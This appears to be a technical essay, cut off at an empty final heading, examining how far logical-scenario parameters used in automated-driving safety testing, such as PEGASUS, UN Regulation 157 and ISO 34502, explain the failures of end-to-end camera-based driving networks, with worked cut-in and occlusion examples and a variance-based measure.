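# Whether logical-scenario parameters capture what end-to-end driving networks respond to

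## What a logical scenario specifies and what a driving network receives

An automated vehicle has software that steers, accelerates and brakes for at least part of a journey. Much of the evidence that it is safe to put into service comes from scenario-based testing. Engineers describe a traffic situation, such as a car pulling into the lane ahead, with a few numbers for speeds, distances and times, then run the system through many versions of it, mostly in simulation. This suits software with a separate perception stage, which turns sensor data into a list of objects, and a planner that works from the list. An end-to-end driving network instead uses one learned model to turn camera images and other sensor data into a planned path or control commands. The images contain much that the engineers' numbers usually leave out, such as glare, the colour of a van or a traffic cone on the verge. How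 much of such a network's failures the numbers account for is an open question.

### From test mileage to scenarios

Manufacturers have traditionally validated driver assistance systems by driving them long distances. For self-driving vehicles, the distances become impractical. *Open Problems in Engineering and Quality Assurance of Safety Critical Machine Learning* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2018) puts the driving needed for a statistically significant result at hundreds of thousands to hundreds of billions of miles, most of them uneventful. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (Steimle, Menzel and Maurer, 2021) uses the established term "approval trap" for this problem, in which a manufacturer may be able to build the vehicle but unable to afford the driving needed to validate it.

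The German research project PEGASUS was an attempt to escape the trap. It brought vehicle manufacturers, suppliers, tool vendors, certification bodies and research institutes together to agree on how to test automated driving. According to slides from its successor project VV-Methods, PEGASUS had 17 partners, ran from 2016 to 2019 and covered a single use case, the motorway. Its successors addressed city driving.

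PEGASUS sorted scenarios into three levels, which Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) defined in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*. They used three because experts discussing hazards need sentences, engineers writing requirements need physical quantities with limits, and test benches need exact values. A functional scenario describes the situation in words, from an agreed vocabulary. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and gives each a range, optionally with a probability distribution and with conditions that tie parameters together (an overtaking car has to be faster than the car it overtakes). A concrete scenario fixes one value for every parameter, and only concrete scenarios can be run as tests.

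*Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) expresses the same definition in symbols. A logical scenario L has parameters α₁, …, αₙ with ranges V₁, …, Vₙ, each a set of real numbers. The ranges span a space V₁ × … × Vₙ, and a concrete scenario is one point in it. ASAM's *Scenario abstraction*, part of current industry documentation, adds an "abstract" level that is machine-readable but specifies only the scenario's intent. Under its definitions, removing one value from a concrete scenario makes it a logical one.

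### A cut-in, worked through

In the functional scenario, a slower car on a motorway moves from the next lane to a short distance ahead of the ego vehicle, which is the vehicle driven by the system under test. Four parameters turn this verbal description into a logical scenario.

| Parameter | Range (logical scenario) | Value (one concrete scenario) |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the ego vehicle | 60 to 130 km/h | 110 km/h |
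| Speed of the other car relative to the ego vehicle | −40 to 0 km/h | −20 km/h |
| Gap when the lane change begins | 5 to 60 m | 25 m |
| Duration of the lane change | 2 to 7 s | 4 s |

These ranges are illustrative, though the upper speed comes from PEGASUS (2019), whose example function was a "highway chauffeur" for speeds from 0 to 130 km/h. With the values on the right, the ego vehicle gains 5.6 metres on the other car every second. If neither changes speed, the 25-metre gap closes in 4.5 seconds, and less than three metres remain when the lane change ends. A 50-metre gap would give the ego vehicle nine seconds, which is plenty. These few values determine much of the danger in a cut-in, whether or not the driver is human.

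Recorded traffic further supports the approach. *Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in the Frontal Cut-in Scenario* (2016) drew on 403,581 lane changes from 98 cars that covered over two million miles. The researchers used the 173,692 in which the gap was closing to build a statistical model with only three variables: the speed of the car changing lanes, the distance to it and the time to collision. Such distributions matter because testers care about how often a situation occurs as well as how difficult it is. Hungar's *Formalizing scenarios for safety testing* (2018) approximates risk by multiplying the frequency of each harmful event by the probability of not avoiding an accident and by the severity, then adding up the results.

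In *Parameterisation of lane-change scenarios from real-world data*, Karunakaran, Berrio and colleagues (2022) found a nine-parameter description too coarse and proposed eighteen parameters for a cut-in, including speed, distance and elapsed time at several points of the manoeuvre. They tested the list by using it to replay real lane changes and measuring how far the simulated car's path deviated from the real car's. This is a sensible test of whether the parameters reproduce motion, but a replay could pass it perfectly with the wrong vehicle colours and sun position, because all eighteen parameters are speeds, distances, times and lane positions.

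Testers cannot run every point in the parameter space, so they sample it and infer what happens between the samples. Neurohr and colleagues observe that this inference often assumes smoothness, meaning that a slight change in a parameter should produce only a slight change in the outcome. They are wary of this assumption where machine learning processes the sensor data, because a minor change in an input can change the classification.

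### Weather and light can be parameters too

It would be easy to conclude that logical scenarios are about traffic and have no room for appearance, that is, for how a scene looks to the sensors when the position and motion of everything in it stay fixed. The format has no such restriction. PEGASUS described a scene in layers, and Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues (2020), in *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic*, extended the scheme from motorways to cities:

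1. the road network, with its markings, permanent signs and traffic lights;
2. roadside structures such as buildings, trees, guardrails and street lamps;
3. temporary changes to these, including roadworks, traffic cones and a fallen tree lying on the road;
4. dynamic objects, meaning anything that moves or could move, from parked cars to animals;
5. environmental conditions, among them rain, fog, a wet road, the position of the sun and artificial light;
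6. digital information, such as messages between vehicles and the current state of traffic lights.

All four parameters of the cut-in belong to layer 4. A tester could add sun height and rainfall from layer 5, or a cone from layer 3, and still have a valid logical scenario.

A tester may not have the resources to run every combination of parameter values. Ten values for each of four parameters make 10,000 combinations, and three more parameters raise that to ten million. Testers therefore leave some parameters out, depending on what they think they are testing. Scholtes and colleagues note that one can test a motion-planning function without interference from roadside structures or weather, whereas both matter for a perception function. Leaving them out is harder to justify for an end-to-end network, which may have no separate planning function to test.

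The layers also have gaps. They are meant to describe the world independently of any one road user, so they do not record which objects are hidden from which road users, although this can be calculated from the positions of everything else. Reflections, contamination and the surface materials of surrounding objects are harder to account for. Scholtes and colleagues expect machine perception to require new properties or finer descriptions for these, which they leave to future work. An unlisted factor is anything that reaches the sensors or the network without being a parameter of the logical scenario in use. A factor may be unlisted because nobody made the effort to list it or because there is no settled way to describe it.

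### What goes into the network and what comes out

In *The Constant Eye*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write an end-to-end planner as T = f(Φ(I), s), where I is the camera images, placed side by side. The visual backbone Φ condenses the images into a grid of features. The planning head f combines these features with auxiliary inputs s, such as the vehicle's own motion, to produce T, a series of waypoints for the vehicle to follow. The formula has no terms for gap or relative speed, so the network has to infer them from the pixels, along with any other information that was useful during training.

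Some networks do output detected objects as an intermediate step. *NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski et al., 2024) tests two of them, UniAD and VAD. Both take images from all around the vehicle, data on its motion and a command (left, right or straight on), and output waypoints up to three seconds ahead. They have distinct perception and planning modules, but the modules are connected by learned feature vectors, which can carry more information than a list of object positions.

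Planning heads differ in how they produce a path. A regression planner such as LTF computes a single path directly, which is a problem when passing on the left and passing on the right are equally good. DiffusionDrive, a diffusion planner, starts with noise centred on 20 typical paths and denoises it in a few steps. GTRS-Dense is a trajectory-scoring planner. It predicts how each path in a large set of candidates would score on criteria such as avoiding collisions and staying on the drivable area, then selects the path with the best weighted total.

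Vision-language driving models include a network trained on both images and text. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) evaluates several models of this kind, including SimLingo, which drives from a single front camera and can also describe the scene in words, and Orion, which passes six camera views to a language model. It also evaluates TransFuser++, which combines camera images with data from LiDAR, a laser sensor that measures distance directly.

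Unlike end-to-end driving networks, privileged planners receive the true positions of objects from the simulator and no images. Some, such as PlanT 2.0 and PLUTO, are learned, while others follow hand-written rules. Their input resembles a filled-in scenario description, so changing the paint or light without moving the objects cannot affect them.

### Simulators and scores

In an open-loop test, the network receives recorded sensor data, and its plan has no effect on what comes next. Testers compare the plan with the path the human driver took. This is easy to run, but Ljungbergh and colleagues point out that two different paths may be equally good, in which case the comparison penalises a good plan for differing from the driver's path. The test also never puts the vehicle where the network's own mistakes would have taken it. In a closed-loop test, the plan moves the vehicle, and the next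 images depend on where it went. A simulator that only moves boxes is enough to test a privileged planner, but an end-to-end network needs new, realistic images at every step.

Most academic work gets them from CARLA, a driving simulator built from computer graphics, in which the weather and time of day are adjustable. Bench2Drive, a widely used benchmark built on CARLA, tests driving on 220 short routes covering 44 types of scenario. Gerstenecker and colleagues call CARLA the de facto standard for closed-loop research, but they criticize its usual benchmarks for drawing on a small set of 3D models and generally testing networks on the same scenarios they trained on. A high score may therefore partly reflect memorization.

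In neural rendering, a model learns a three-dimensional scene from a recording of a real drive. It can then produce camera images from positions the recording vehicle never occupied, with other cars moved, removed or added. In *NeuroNCAP*, the simulator renders the images, the network plans, a controller converts the plan into steering and acceleration, and a simple vehicle model moves the car one step. This cycle repeats until there is a crash or the scenario ends. The renderer could handle only rigid objects, so no test puts a pedestrian on a collision course. NAVSIM-v2 lies between open and closed loop. *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes it as a two-stage test that renders new camera views from displaced vehicle positions to see whether a network recovers. The older NAVSIM-v1 has less room to separate the best methods, which score above 90 points.

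The usual result of a CARLA test is the driving score, the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* define the factor as P = 1 / (1 + Σ cⱼnⱼ), where nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j and cⱼ is their weight: 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for another vehicle, 0.6 for a fixed object and 0.4 for running a red light. A network that finishes its route but hits two cars scores 100 / 2.4, or about 42. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, which multiply the score by 0.6 for each such collision, it would score 36. CARLA's organisers changed the rule in March 2025 because entrants had learned to stop early to protect their scores, and the organisers advise against comparing results across the two versions. Very different drives can also receive the same score. A network scores 50 if it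 completes the route but hits a pedestrian, or if it drives without infractions but stops halfway. Many studies therefore also report a success rate, the share of routes completed without a disqualifying infraction.

*Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) uses a common score to test whether images give a planner anything that true object positions do not. It first swapped the inputs of two planners, PLUTO and VAD. PLUTO scored 64.74 with true scene data and 61.37 with features that VAD's perception had extracted from camera images. VAD improved from 44.31 to 48.76 when it got the true data. The researchers then gave five privileged planners camera images in addition to the true data. They found no consistent gain on Bench2Drive, though three of the five improved on NAVSIM, which uses real footage. In CARLA, at least, a structured description seems to contain nearly everything a planner can use well, which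 counts in favour of parameters. However, that description includes every actor, lane and traffic light, which is much more than four numbers, and a network can also respond to things that don't help it drive.

Suppose a tester runs the concrete cut-in twice, with the same model of car, the same speeds, the same 25 metres and the same four seconds. In one run the car is dark and the sun is high; in the other the car is white and the sun is low behind it. All four parameters have the same values in both runs, and a privileged planner would receive identical input. The end-to-end network receives different images, so it may behave differently in the two runs.

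## What it would mean for parameters to account for failures

If the network brakes in time in one of those two cut-ins and crashes in the other, the four parameters did not determine the outcome. They may still determine it in most other cut-ins, where the gap leaves either ample room to brake or none. Judging how far the parameters account for failures therefore requires a measure. It also requires distinguishing three claims that people easily confuse: that the scenario format can express a factor, that the test set samples it, and that the network's failures depend on it.

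### Expressing a factor, sampling it and depending on it

A logical scenario can include parameters from any of the six layers, but a written description may still leave some of the traffic's behaviour unspecified. In *Augmenting Scenario Description Languages for Intelligence Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, Tang, Bruto da Costa and colleagues use a language that specifies manoeuvres but leaves the exact paths to the simulator. A car cutting in could therefore move differently in two simulators that follow the same description.

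A test set may cover only a small part of what its format can describe. For example, a parked vehicle's position is easy to specify, but CARLA's standard parked-vehicle scenario always puts the vehicle that juts into the lane in the same place. Gerstenecker and colleagues built a variant that accepts any position, orientation and 3D model.

Sampling a factor does not make a driving system depend on it. A privileged planner, for example, drives identically at every height of the sun. Only experiments on a particular network can establish whether it depends on a factor, and they can reveal that dependence only if the test parameters express the factor and the tests sample different values of it. If a network fails when the sun is low, a test set that always runs at noon will never show the failures, and one that varies the sun's height without recording it will make them look random.

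### The share that parameters explain

Let θ be the values of all the parameters in a concrete scenario and ν the unlisted factors. The images entering the network are I = g(θ, ν), where g is the world or the simulator. (In closed loop, the images also depend on the network's earlier actions, but those followed from earlier images.) If a tester fixes θ and runs the test many times while ν varies as it would on the road, p(θ) is the fraction of runs that fail.

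Score each run Y = 1 for a failure and Y = 0 for a pass. The law of total variance splits the variation in the outcomes into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var[p(θ)] + E[p(θ)(1 − p(θ))]

The first part is the variance of the failure rate between concrete scenarios. The second is the average variance within them, which remains even when every parameter value is known. Dividing the first part by the total variance gives the share of it that the parameters explain. In each row of this table, 30% of all runs fail.

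| Failure rates of the concrete scenarios | Variance between | Average variance within | Total | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half fail 10% of the time, half 50% | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 19% |
| Half never fail, half fail 60% of the time | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 43% |
| 70% never fail, 30% always fail | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 | 100% |

This measure is strict, as the middle row shows. The parameters identify exactly which half of the scenarios contains all the failures, but they explain less than half the variance because they cannot predict which 60% of the runs in that half will fail. The share of variance explained can never exceed the failure rate of the concrete scenario that fails most often. For a good network that fails in 2% of runs in half the scenarios and never in the others, the share is about 1%. A low share is therefore weak evidence that the parameters are the wrong ones,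 and the failure rates themselves are worth examining.

The share also depends on which concrete scenarios the tester includes. Adding impossible scenarios raises the share, because every system fails them. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) criticises many test generators for producing situations that the vehicle could not handle. It cites an evaluation in which 25 of 104 accidents on CARLA's leaderboard were not attributable to the vehicle under test.

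A parameter can also explain variance in failures without causing them. If every narrow-gap scenario happens to use the same white van, p(θ) will include the van's effect and make it look like an effect of the gap.

### Separating unlisted factors from chance

The variance within concrete scenarios combines the effect of unlisted factors with the randomness of re-running a test. Two runs with the same θ and the same ν can still end differently, as they do in CARLA. One reason, which Tang and colleagues mention, is that the simulator and the driving software exchange messages asynchronously, so the vehicle may take an unpredictable time to start moving.

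A concrete scenario can fail half the time because half of its possible renderings always fail and the others never do, or because every rendering fails on half its runs. Both cases give p(θ) = 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, but appearance matters only in the first. Running each rendering twice distinguishes them, since the paired results always agree in the first case and disagree half the time in the second. More generally, half the rate of disagreement estimates the variance due to chance. If 10% of pairs disagreed in the top row of the table, chance would account for 0.05 of the 0.17 variance and unlisted factors for 0.12.

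This only works if the repeat holds ν fixed. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026), a study of how a vehicle should direct its object detector, ran each CARLA route with three traffic seeds, numbers that fix the simulator's random choices about traffic. Different seeds can put different cars in view, so comparing the runs measures the combined effect of chance and one unlisted factor, the surrounding traffic.

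### A child behind a van

Occlusion shows that a small unlisted factor can reverse a result, though its effect may be limited. A child walking at 1.5 m/s appears from behind a van, 1.8 metres from the path of a car travelling at 10 m/s. The child will reach that path in 1.2 seconds, in which time the car would travel 12 metres. Braking at 8 m/s² takes 10² / (2 × 8) = 6.25 metres. To stop within the 12 metres, the car can travel only 5.75 metres before the brakes act, which takes just under 0.58 seconds.

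With a reaction delay of 0.4 seconds, the car needs 4 + 6.25 = 10.25 metres to stop and does so in time. With a delay of 0.6 seconds, it needs 12.25 metres and hits the child at about 2 m/s. Foliage in front of the child, or a dark coat against a dark hedge, could delay recognition by those 0.2 seconds without changing any listed parameter. Another 0.2 seconds of delay would raise the impact speed to 6 m/s.

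The extra delay changes the result only if the child appears when the car is between 10.25 and 12.25 metres away. With either delay, the car hits the child at shorter distances and stops in time at longer ones. Suppose the tester varies this distance evenly from 5 to 25 metres, and half the renderings cause a delay of 0.4 seconds and half a delay of 0.6. The result then depends on the rendering in only a tenth of the concrete scenarios, and distance explains 88% of the variance in the result. If the tester samples only distances between 10.25 and 12.25 metres, distance explains none of the variance.

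A rendering in which the network never recognises the child lowers the share that parameters account for far more, because it leads to a collision at every distance. If half the renderings did this and the others caused a delay of 0.4 seconds, the share would drop from 88% to 21%. Parameters can thus account for most failures when unlisted factors only delay the network's response, but for few when those factors prevent it from recognising the child at all.

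Whether the car hits the child also depends on the braking assumption. *Check Your Blind Spots* uses 6 m/s² and a 0.4-second allowance to judge whether a collision was preventable. With those values the car needs 12.3 metres to stop, so it hits the child even in the favourable rendering. By the study's rule, which also excludes side and rear impacts, braking could not have prevented most of the collisions on its 155 CARLA routes.

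*OnCue* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough check on how often a short delay determines whether a collision can be avoided. The researchers added hidden pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles to recorded traffic, then searched up to 1,316 manoeuvres for one that would avoid the collision. In 484 tests, at least one manoeuvre was safe if it began as soon as the hazard became visible. After a delay of 0.3 seconds, 412 of those tests still had a safe manoeuvre, and after 0.5 seconds 378 did. The last 0.2 seconds therefore removed every safe manoeuvre in 34 tests, or 7% of the 484. The search used the future movements of all the other traffic, so these figures describe what was possible. A network that brakes gently or hesitates has a different margin, so the same delay could change the outcome in more or fewer tests.

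### Hidden road users in closed-loop tests

The van hides the child because of where the van, the child and the car are, so a tester who lists those positions can calculate the occlusion. Ma and colleagues trace straight lines from a sensor 2.3 metres above the road and count a road user as visible once the lines reach any part of it for three consecutive frames. A tester cannot calculate the effects of leaves, spray, dirt on the lens or reflections in a windscreen from a list of positions. The calculation gives the moment when the network could first detect something, which may be earlier than when it recognises a child.

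Ma and colleagues can calculate visibility, so they can make it a parameter. They varied the time between a hazard's appearance and its arrival at the conflict point from one to three seconds, keeping the route and the conflict point fixed. For PDM-Closed, a planner that chooses among candidate paths, cyclist collisions fell from 59.1% with one second of warning to 5.5% with three. LatentDriver, a learned planner, collided more often with the longer warning. With the shorter warning, it had apparently been passing the conflict point before the cyclist arrived. In the 29 situations where it was safe with one second and crashed with three, it ran about a second ahead of the reference car. A shorter warning also required a faster cyclist, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of visibility.

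In another test, the researchers made the obstructing vehicles transparent in cases where they had found a safe manoeuvre only with earlier visibility. Pedestrian collisions dropped from 100% to 7.2% for a simple car-following planner but stayed at 73.9% for LatentDriver, probably because its input covers only a limited area around the car. The effect of this listed factor therefore depended on the planner. But LatentDriver receives objects as input, so this experiment cannot show how an end-to-end network responds to a half-hidden shape in an image.

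In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested three networks that drive from camera images. They reconstructed real street scenes, inserted a vehicle and had a pedestrian emerge from behind it. They measured difficulty by the time to collision when the pedestrian first became visible, which ranged from 1.1 to 2 seconds. They paired each test with a control that had the same vehicle but no pedestrian. Over 163 closed-loop pairs, AutoVLA hit the pedestrian in 35.6% of tests and ReCogDrive in 43.6%, while at least 98% of the control runs for each ended without incident. The third network, LAW, barely moved and therefore hit no pedestrians.

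Removing one listed actor removed nearly all the failures, which is good evidence for parameters, but it does not explain why AutoVLA hit some pedestrians and avoided others. The pedestrians and obstructing vehicles came from varied collections of 3D models, but the researchers group failures only by time to collision, and this grouping would not reveal an effect of clothing or vehicle type.

Further training on such scenes helped the two vision-language networks mainly by making them slow down before the obstructing vehicle, but they still braked weakly after the pedestrian appeared. On a test track with a dummy, ReCogDrive got past safely in one of five trials before this training and four of five afterwards. The trained network was travelling more slowly when the dummy emerged, which gave it a median of 3.6 seconds before the conflict point instead of 1.9. A lapse of 0.2 seconds matters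 less when a network slows early, because it has more time to spare.

*Safe2Drive* (Sahu, Panda and colleagues, 2026) tested two end-to-end networks in CARLA on 15 routes with hidden road users, including a child behind a bus and a worker behind a construction vehicle. LEAD, which uses cameras, LiDAR and radar, had a collision on 60% of the routes and SimLingo on 40%. In a separate case, a child runs across the road on a stormy night. The child was in SimLingo's camera view for only 0.65 seconds before an impact at 35.9 km/h. A car at that speed travels about 6.5 metres in 0.65 seconds, so even an instant reaction would barely have been enough. LEAD approached more slowly and had the child in view for 1.2 seconds, but it alternated between braking and accelerating and hit the child at 20.7 km/h. Speed and timing largely explain SimLingo's collision, but they explain much less of LEAD's.

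Scenarios can also leave out hidden road users from the start, because many are built from a car's recordings, which miss anything its sensors could not detect. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DriveE2E*, avoided this by filming 15 Beijing intersections from elevated roadside cameras and recreating the traffic in CARLA. When they then deleted the road users that did not appear in the test vehicle's cameras on the recorded drive, VAD's driving score rose from 62.29 to 65.89 and UniAD's from 77.62 to 78.49, while the score of another network, TCP, fell from 48.47 to 46.66. The smaller changes could be chance. VAD's gain suggests that scenarios taken from a car's own recordings can be slightly too easy. A tester could correct this sampling fault without adding a new parameter.

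None of these four works holds the positions fixed and varies only how clearly the sensors can make out a road user who is already in view. Parameters are least useful for this part of occlusion, and the closed-loop results above do not test it.

### Triggers that a test set misses

Testers often run each concrete scenario once, with one rendering. Suppose a particular glint on a wet road makes the network fail, and that it occurs in one of every 1,000 renderings. The probability that it appears in none of 300 runs with independently chosen renderings is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%. The tester would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

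Two common conditions make this worse. Using the same default rendering throughout a test set amounts to drawing ν once, however many speeds and gaps the set covers, so its 300 runs are no more likely to include the glint than a single run. The glint may also do harm only at certain parameter values, as with the delay in the example of the child. If it matters in a tenth of the concrete scenarios, only about 30 of the 300 runs could reveal it, and the chance of missing it rises to 97%.

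In principle, the remedy requires little extra testing. A tester who draws a new rendering for every run learns about ν from runs that were already planned. This makes a failure harder to attribute, because θ and ν changed together, but the tester can repeat the failed run with one of them held fixed.

### What scenario coverage can establish

Neurohr and colleagues give a formal reason why a better search of the parameter space does not solve the problem. In such a search, the tester chooses a criticality metric, such as the shortest time to collision, and uses an algorithm to look for parameter values that make it worse. The search can find only dangers that the parameters influence and that the simulator computes accurately. If glare is neither a parameter nor part of the simulator's camera model, the search cannot find a failure caused by glare.

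Tests can miss failures even within the listed parameters. Replacing a continuous range with a few values leaves gaps, and a rare dangerous combination may fall into one. A search algorithm may find one dangerous region and miss another that is not connected to it. Experts who choose the scenarios also cannot guarantee that their list is complete. Recorded data can supplement their judgement, but only if the relevant phenomenon left a trace in the recording and someone included it in the data model. Traffic also changes, so even a complete list would need updating.

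Li and colleagues challenge a different assumption, that one test result is evidence about others. They call a driving system rational if passing a hard test implies passing easier ones. By their definition, one test is at least as hard as another if every safe response to the first would also be safe in the second. For a vehicle merging onto a main road, they estimate the shortest distances to the approaching car and to a stopped car ahead at which the merging vehicle could still safely go first. A rational system that succeeds at those distances should succeed at all longer ones.

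They tested eight systems, four modular and four end-to-end, in four types of scenario. All four end-to-end systems failed easier cases after passing harder ones in one or two of the scenario types, at rates of 1.7% to 7.3% of test cases. Among the modular systems, only Apollo did so. These failures undermine the practice of testing only the hardest case and assuming the system will pass easier ones, but they could occur even if the parameters include every relevant factor. The failure rate might rise and fall irregularly with distance. The parameters would then account for the failures, but the tester would need many more samples to map them.

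The same experiments also provide support for parameters, because the researchers used distances and speeds to decide where to look for what were by far the most common failures. These failures occurred near the boundary between waiting and going, where the systems misjudged whether they could get through first. At intersections with yield signs, they made up between 47.5% and 71.5% of the test cases for seven of the eight systems.

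Li and colleagues also ask whether a system is determinate, meaning that if it succeeds from one starting state, it also succeeds when started from any state the vehicle passed through on the way. Seven of the eight systems violated this when braking, and all eight did when accelerating. Apollo needed 26 metres more to stop from 27.5 m/s when the test began at that speed than when the vehicle had just slowed to it from 30 m/s. A scenario that lists only current speed and distance leaves out what the vehicle was doing a moment earlier, which is a problem for conventional software as well as end-to-end networks.

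Some of their examples come closer to involving factors that are not listed as parameters. Rotating a whole traffic situation on the map can turn a pass into a failure, even though the relative distances and speeds stay the same. LMDrive, an end-to-end system, merged ahead of a car that was 35 metres from the merge point. When the researchers added a second car ten metres behind the first, LMDrive waited for the traffic to pass. The second car should not have affected whether LMDrive had room to go first.

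Tang and colleagues also object to coverage because running every combination of parameter values provides no statistical evidence about the system's underlying capabilities. They propose attaching timed requirements to a scenario, for instance that the system detect the other car within 0.2 seconds of the start and recognise it as a vehicle within another 0.1 seconds. With a log of these times, a tester could see directly if the system recognised the child late. But an end-to-end network may have no output that corresponds to recognising a child, so the tester may have nothing to time.

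Much of this criticism has a good reply. A test set can estimate how often a network fails by sampling ν representatively, without anyone having to list it. Neurohr and colleagues describe a statistical method in which the tester draws concrete scenarios at random from realistic distributions, then estimates the probability of a critical outcome and states the confidence in that estimate. Their formulation allows the simulator itself to be random, so it could vary the light, the paint and the foliage. If 3,000 independent and representative runs produce no failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. This inference does not require the system to be rational, determinate or smooth in its parameters.

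The weak point of this approach is its requirement that the data and simulation be representative. Neurohr and colleagues require an argument that the data came from places similar to those where the vehicle will drive, and a similar argument for the simulator's models. The other difficulty is the number of runs. Testers can reduce it with importance sampling, which draws dangerous values more often than they occur on the road and corrects the estimate afterwards. This works well for short gaps and high closing speeds because testers already know those are dangerous. If nobody has identified a factor, testers don't know which of its values to sample more often, so the dangerous ones appear only at their natural rate.

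## What official scenario catalogues vary

Testers can start from lists of factors that regulators and standards bodies have published. The narrowest list covers little beyond the positions and movements of vehicles. The broadest includes details such as the colour of a cyclist's helmet and wax on the sensor cover.

### Regulation 157 and its reference driver

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping on motorways. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, from the European Commission's research centre, calls it the first global regulation for approving automated driving systems. Annex 3 of the regulation gives guidance on three critical scenarios: the cut-in; the cut-out, in which the vehicle ahead suddenly leaves the lane and may reveal a stationary vehicle; and hard braking by the vehicle ahead.

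The annex gives symbols to thirteen quantities: three initial speeds, four distances between vehicles, the widths of two vehicles and the length of one, the leading vehicle's sideways speed, and how hard and how abruptly it brakes. The same list includes lighting, weather, the road surface, and the type, colour, width and visibility of lane markings, but without symbols. The wording on road friction, curvature and lighting is only that such parameters "could be added". Lane markings are the only objects with a colour, and no parameter distinguishes a van from a sports car of the same length and width.

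The regulation uses a simulated competent and careful human driver to separate preventable crashes from unpreventable ones, which a system is not expected to avoid. The annex offers two models of this driver. In the first, the driver notices a cut-in once the other car has moved 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then needs 0.6 seconds to reach a deceleration of 0.774 g.

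Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 60 km/h and the other car at a steady 40 km/h, so the gap shrinks by 5.6 metres every second. It shrinks by 6.4 metres before the modelled driver starts braking, another 2.9 metres while the braking force builds up and another 0.7 metres before the speeds match. The modelled driver therefore avoids a crash if the gap is at least ten metres when the driver notices the other car. A system that crashes from a gap of 12 metres fails to match the modelled driver, and a crash from eight metres counts as unpreventable.

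The driver in the second model anticipates the conflict and brakes in proportion to the risk. One of its measures of risk rises from 0 at a safe distance to 1 at an unsafe one. The safe distance is

d = vτ + v²/(2b) − u²/(2B) + d₁

where v and u are the speeds of the ego vehicle and the other car, τ is the reaction time, b is comfortable braking for the ego vehicle, B is the hardest braking the other car can manage, and d₁ is the gap that should remain when both have stopped. The unsafe distance assumes that the ego vehicle brakes as hard as it can, and omits d₁.

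These models offer a principled way to remove impossible scenarios, which would inflate the share explained by parameters. But neither model accounts for how the other car looks. In the first, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk, whether at noon or in glare. This is reasonable for a benchmark, which should not become more lenient because a network's perception is poor, but it means the annex gives testers no reason to vary the glare.

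Proposals to amend the regulation continue. One from April 2026, listed on the vehicle-rule tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, concerns how manufacturers and authorities report incidents.

### Disturbances derived from sensor physics

ISO 34502, the international standard for scenario-based safety evaluation, covers much more. It grew out of work by Japanese industry, and the current version of that work is the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026). The framework divides driving into perception, decision and operation, and assigns a class of disturbance to each. Perception disturbances prevent the sensors from detecting or recognising the surroundings correctly. Traffic disturbances arise from the road layout and the positions and movements of road users. Vehicle-dynamics disturbances, which ISO 34502 calls vehicle-control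 disturbances, include side winds and slippery roads that make the vehicle hard to control even when it has perceived and decided correctly.

The traffic part resembles Regulation 157 but is larger in scale. Four kinds of road section, three ego manoeuvres and the possible positions and movements of another vehicle give 58 feasible combinations. Additional scenarios cover motorcycles, cyclists and pedestrians. The ranges for parameters such as relative speed come from recorded traffic.

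Projects such as PEGASUS build their catalogues from recorded traffic and accidents. The association treated perception differently because the public recordings are mostly images and trajectories, which often do not show why a sensor misread something. Its framework therefore starts from how each sensor works. For a camera, analysts first list what might disturb it on the vehicle, in the surroundings or on the object it needs to recognise. They then list how the camera can fail at each stage, from the lens, image sensor and image processing to the software that extracts features and classifies, locates and tracks objects. Finally, they cross the two lists in a matrix and rate each effect as small, medium or great.

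The rows of this matrix show that scenario testing takes appearance into account. They include the dashboard's reflection in the windscreen, the shadow of a guardrail, a flying transparent plastic bag, yellow lines that look white under sodium lamps, and traffic lights with flickering LEDs. For fallen objects, they include the colours and patterns of cardboard boxes, blue tarpaulins and carpets. For pedestrians, they include hair colour, clothes, baggage, posture and transparent umbrellas.

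Fog shows how a row becomes a set of parameters. Light from a car weakens on its way to the camera, while the fog scatters other light into the same line of sight. The framework describes this with a standard formula:

L = L₀e^(−σd) + L_f(1 − e^(−σd))

L₀ is the car's brightness without fog, L_f is the brightness of the background, d is the distance to the car, and σ is the rate at which the fog weakens light. As d grows, the car's apparent brightness approaches that of the background, and a fraction e^(−σd) of the original contrast remains. If visibility V is the distance at which 5% remains, σ is about 3/V.

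One limit the framework mentions is a visibility of 50 metres, below which authorities close the road. At that visibility, a car 25 metres away keeps 22% of its contrast, compared with 69% at a visibility of 200 metres. The framework makes the test harder still by matching the car's colour to its background, with black or grey cars on asphalt and concrete and white cars on snow. It then runs ordinary cut-in, cut-out and braking scenarios under these conditions. A cut-in has the speeds and gaps of Regulation 157 plus parameters for visibility, brightness and paint.

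A camera sets its exposure partly from the average brightness of the previous frame, and any pixel too bright for the resulting range turns white and loses its detail. In the glare of a low sun, a white car may therefore lose part of its outline, while a dark car at noon would not. A simulator can vary the luminance, exposure time and gain used to calculate this effect.

A system passes if, while the disturbance is present, it avoids collisions at least as well as the careful driver. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association applies this rule to the whole system, not to each sensor, so it works equally well for an end-to-end network that does not output a list of objects.

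### Triggering conditions

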